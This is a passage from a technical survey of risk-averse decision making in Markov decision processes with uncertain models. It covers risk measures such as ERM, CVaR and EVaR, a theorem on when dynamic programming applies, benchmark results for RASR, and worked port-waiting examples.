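A fixed model can also change which kind of policy is best, even for an owner who cares only about the mean. If the chance of opening is redrawn daily, always waiting is the best policy and is worth −2. If the chance is fixed at 5% or 15%, always waiting is worth −2.67 and leaving at once is worth −2.5, but waiting for up to eight days and then leaving is best, at −2.33. Each closed day makes the 5% port more likely, raising its probability from 50% to 71% after eight closed days, and a stationary policy cannot use this information.

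An unknown fee has a similar effect on a risk-averse owner, even one who never sees the bill during the voyage. At β = 0.1, a ship with a known fee of 0.2 should always wait. If the fee is fixed at either 0.1 or 0.3 but the owner doesn't know which, the ship should leave after 24 days. With known rewards, money already lost multiplies the expectations for waiting and leaving by the same factor, so it doesn't change the choice. With an unknown fee, the factor grows faster for the higher fee, so that possibility counts for more as the wait goes on.

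### How RASR performed in tests

Hau and colleagues compared RASR with seven other methods on three problems with redrawn models. The scores below are the EVaR at α = 1% for RASR and four of the others:

| Method | River | Population | Inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RASR, with EVaR for model and luck | 50 | −7020 | 294 |
| ERM for the model, mean for luck | 45 | −8628 | 290 |
| CVaR for the model, mean for luck | 34 | −8714 | 280 |
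| Average model, CVaR for luck | 23 | −7238 | 290 |
| Mean for both | 7 | −7259 | 287 |

RASR should do well here, because the score is the objective it optimizes and the test problems meet its assumption about the model. The population problem is more informative. Both methods that guard only against model errors did worse there than the method that ignores risk. The errors they guard against cancel out when the model is redrawn, so these tests do not show how the methods would compare if the model were wrong in the same way throughout an episode.

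### Fixed models and pessimistic beliefs

*Markov Decision Processes under Ambiguity* (Bäuerle and Rieder, 2019) studies a fixed model over a limited number of steps. One unknown parameter affects both the transition probabilities and the costs, and the decision maker observes only the states. The paper applies the ERM to uncertainty about the parameter and takes the mean over luck, because experiments suggest that people treat unknown odds differently from known ones. For example, most people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mix.

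The optimal policy is provably also optimal for a risk-neutral decision maker with a more pessimistic initial belief. Suppose the port's chance of opening is either 5% or 15%, and the owner applies the ERM at β = 1 to the average return in each case. The pessimistic belief gives the 5% case a probability of 65% instead of 50%, and the owner should leave after two or three days instead of eight.

This approach covers rewards and transitions together, but it does not account for bad luck within each model. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) keeps a risk measure for the unknown model and replaces the average cost inside that measure with a general convex loss.

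### What dynamic programming can handle

Dynamic programming computes values step by step, from the value of the next state to that of the current one. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, determine which risk measures over uncertain transition probabilities allow this. They average over luck and apply a risk measure ρ to the result, so the value of a policy from state s is

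V(s) = ρ( E[X | P, start in s] ).

For dynamic programming to work, every stationary policy π must satisfy

V(s) = ρ( Σ P(s, π(s), s′) · (r(s, π(s), s′) + γ · V(s′)) ),

where the sum runs over the next states s′. (For a randomized policy, one also averages over the actions.) A second condition requires the same equation, with a maximum over policies, for the best value. If both conditions hold and ρ is monotone and translation-invariant, some stationary policy is optimal, and value iteration and policy iteration find it.

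The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The rewards are known and discounted, and there are finitely many states and actions.
- The measure ρ is law-invariant and not constant.
- The equation has to hold in every problem where the transition probabilities of different states are independent and the possible models form a convex set.

It comes in two versions. One assumes that ρ is monotone, and the other that small changes in the quantiles change ρ only slightly. Only these measures then satisfy either condition:

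| Assumption about ρ | Model redrawn at every step | Model fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone | Worst case, best case, mean | Worst case, best case |
| Continuous | Mean | None |

The theorem rules out VaR, CVaR, ERM and EVaR, whether the model is redrawn or fixed. A small example shows why the ERM fails. Suppose a process moves to state B with probability 1/2 and otherwise ends, and the average return from B is an uncertain quantity Y. Under a risk measure ρ, the value at the start is ρ[Y/2], but the step-by-step equation gives ρ[Y]/2. The two agree only if ρ is positively homogeneous, and the ERM is not. If Y is uniform between 0 and 1 and β = 1, the true value under the ERM is 0.240, but the equation gives 0.229.

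Now suppose the process moves to B or to another state C with equal probability, and the returns Y and Z from the two states are independent. The equation is then correct only if ρ[Y + Z] = ρ[Y] + ρ[Z]. CVaR and EVaR do not satisfy this condition, because the worst cases of independent quantities rarely occur together.

For monotone measures, Benyamine and colleagues complete the proof with a known theorem that any monotone measure with this additive property is a mixture of ERMs, including those with negative β. Homogeneity rules out every ERM except the worst case, the mean and the best case, and a further condition on products of independent quantities rules out mixtures of these three.

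When the model is uncertain but stays the same at every step, even the mean does not satisfy the Bellman equation. In one example, a process gives a reward of 1 per step and continues with an unknown probability, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of γ = 1/2, the average value is 2 · log 2 ≈ 1.386, but putting this value into the right-hand side of the equation gives 1.347. The two differ because the equation uses the same uniform distribution after the first step, although a process that has continued once probably has a high chance of continuing again.

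The theorem covers risk measures that apply only to uncertainty about the model and stay the same at every step, so it is consistent with the results for RASR, which uses dynamic programming with the ERM. RASR applies the ERM to luck as well, so the tower property holds, and it lowers β over time to account for discounting.

Benyamine and colleagues note that total rewards would need a separate analysis. But the two examples with states B and C involve no discounting, so VaR, CVaR, ERM and EVaR fail for total rewards too. A chance of ending the episode causes the same difficulty as a discount factor.

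### Ways around the limit

The theorem rules out one kind of algorithm, and other methods may still solve the problem. However, fixed models are hard in any case, because maximizing even the mean over two equally likely models is NP-hard. The options include:

- **Adding information to the state.** In the port with an unknown chance of opening, the number of closed days is enough. In general, the state has to include the current belief about the model, which can take many values.
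- **Giving up law-invariance.** *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) applies a quantile to the uncertain transition probabilities separately in each state. The values are then harder to interpret, as with other nested measures.
- **Searching over policies directly**, with gradient methods or, for deterministic policies, with the mixed-integer program of Ruan and colleagues.

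A user can also compute several policies under different models and compare them by simulation. Each simulated episode should use one randomly drawn model throughout. The returns then reflect both bad luck and model uncertainty, and the user can estimate any risk measure from them.

When the rewards are the only uncertain part of the model and luck averages out, the theorem matters less, because a convex program can find the best x directly, as BROIL does for CVaR.

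### Total rewards when each reward lies in an interval

The total-reward methods also extend to uncertain rewards in a simple case. This result and the one in the next subsection do not seem to appear in the literature, but both have short proofs.

Suppose the transition probabilities are known, the MDP is transient, and each reward r(s, a) is known only to lie between a lower limit l(s, a) and an upper limit. Fix a policy that does not respond to the rewards. The probabilities of the possible paths do not depend on the rewards, and on every path the return is at least as high as it would be under the lower limits. Because the ERM is monotone,

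ERM_β[X under r] ≥ ERM_β[X under l].

The lower limits are thus the worst case for every such policy. Running the total-reward method with l as the reward function finds the policy with the best guaranteed ERM. The same holds for EVaR, and the guarantee remains valid if the rewards change from step to step within their intervals.

However, the value under the lower limits must be finite. Lower rewards raise the weights exp(−βr), which makes the condition on the spectral radius harder to meet. If the port's fee lies between 0.18 and 0.22, the calculation uses 0.22. The ERM of waiting is then finite only for β below 0.48, compared with 0.53 at a fee of 0.2. This 10% error in the fee affects the decision more, nearly halving the risk aversion at which the ship should leave, from β = 0.203 to 0.115.

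A policy that observes the rewards cannot have a better guarantee, because all rewards might be at their lower limits. Grand-Clément proves a related result for average discounted returns, that observing the rewards does not improve the worst case if the set of possible reward functions is convex and compact. Observing them can help if the set is a finite list. Suppose one of two actions always gives a reward of 1 and the other 0, but we don't know which. At γ = 0.9, a stationary policy can guarantee an average discounted return of only 5, while trying one action at random and then keeping the better one gives 9.5. If the set also includes the case where both actions give 1/2, the best guarantee is 5 whether or not the policy observes the rewards.

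The interval method is too pessimistic if the errors are independent, because it assumes that every reward is at its lower limit.

### The worst-case mean without discounting

Ruan and colleagues' formula for the worst-case mean over a Wasserstein ball, μ·x − θ · ‖x‖_*, also holds for total rewards in a transient MDP, because its proof only requires the average return r·x to be linear in r.

Without discounting, if the norm is the largest single error, ‖x‖_* is no longer the same for every policy. It is the average length of an episode, so the penalty favours policies that finish early. In the port example, the worst-case mean is −2 − 10θ for waiting and −2.5 − θ for leaving, so leaving is better once θ exceeds 0.056. The interval method gives the same threshold for a risk-neutral owner if every reward may be off by θ in either direction.

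The formula for the mean does not extend to the ERM. The ball contains distributions in which a small share ε of the probability has moved a distance of θ/ε. This shift lowers the mean by a limited amount, but it multiplies part of the expectation of exp(−βX) by a factor that grows exponentially in 1/ε. As ε goes to zero, the ERM falls to minus infinity for every policy, however small the radius. Using the ERM to guard against both bad luck and an unknown reward distribution therefore requires limits on the rewards, such as the intervals above.
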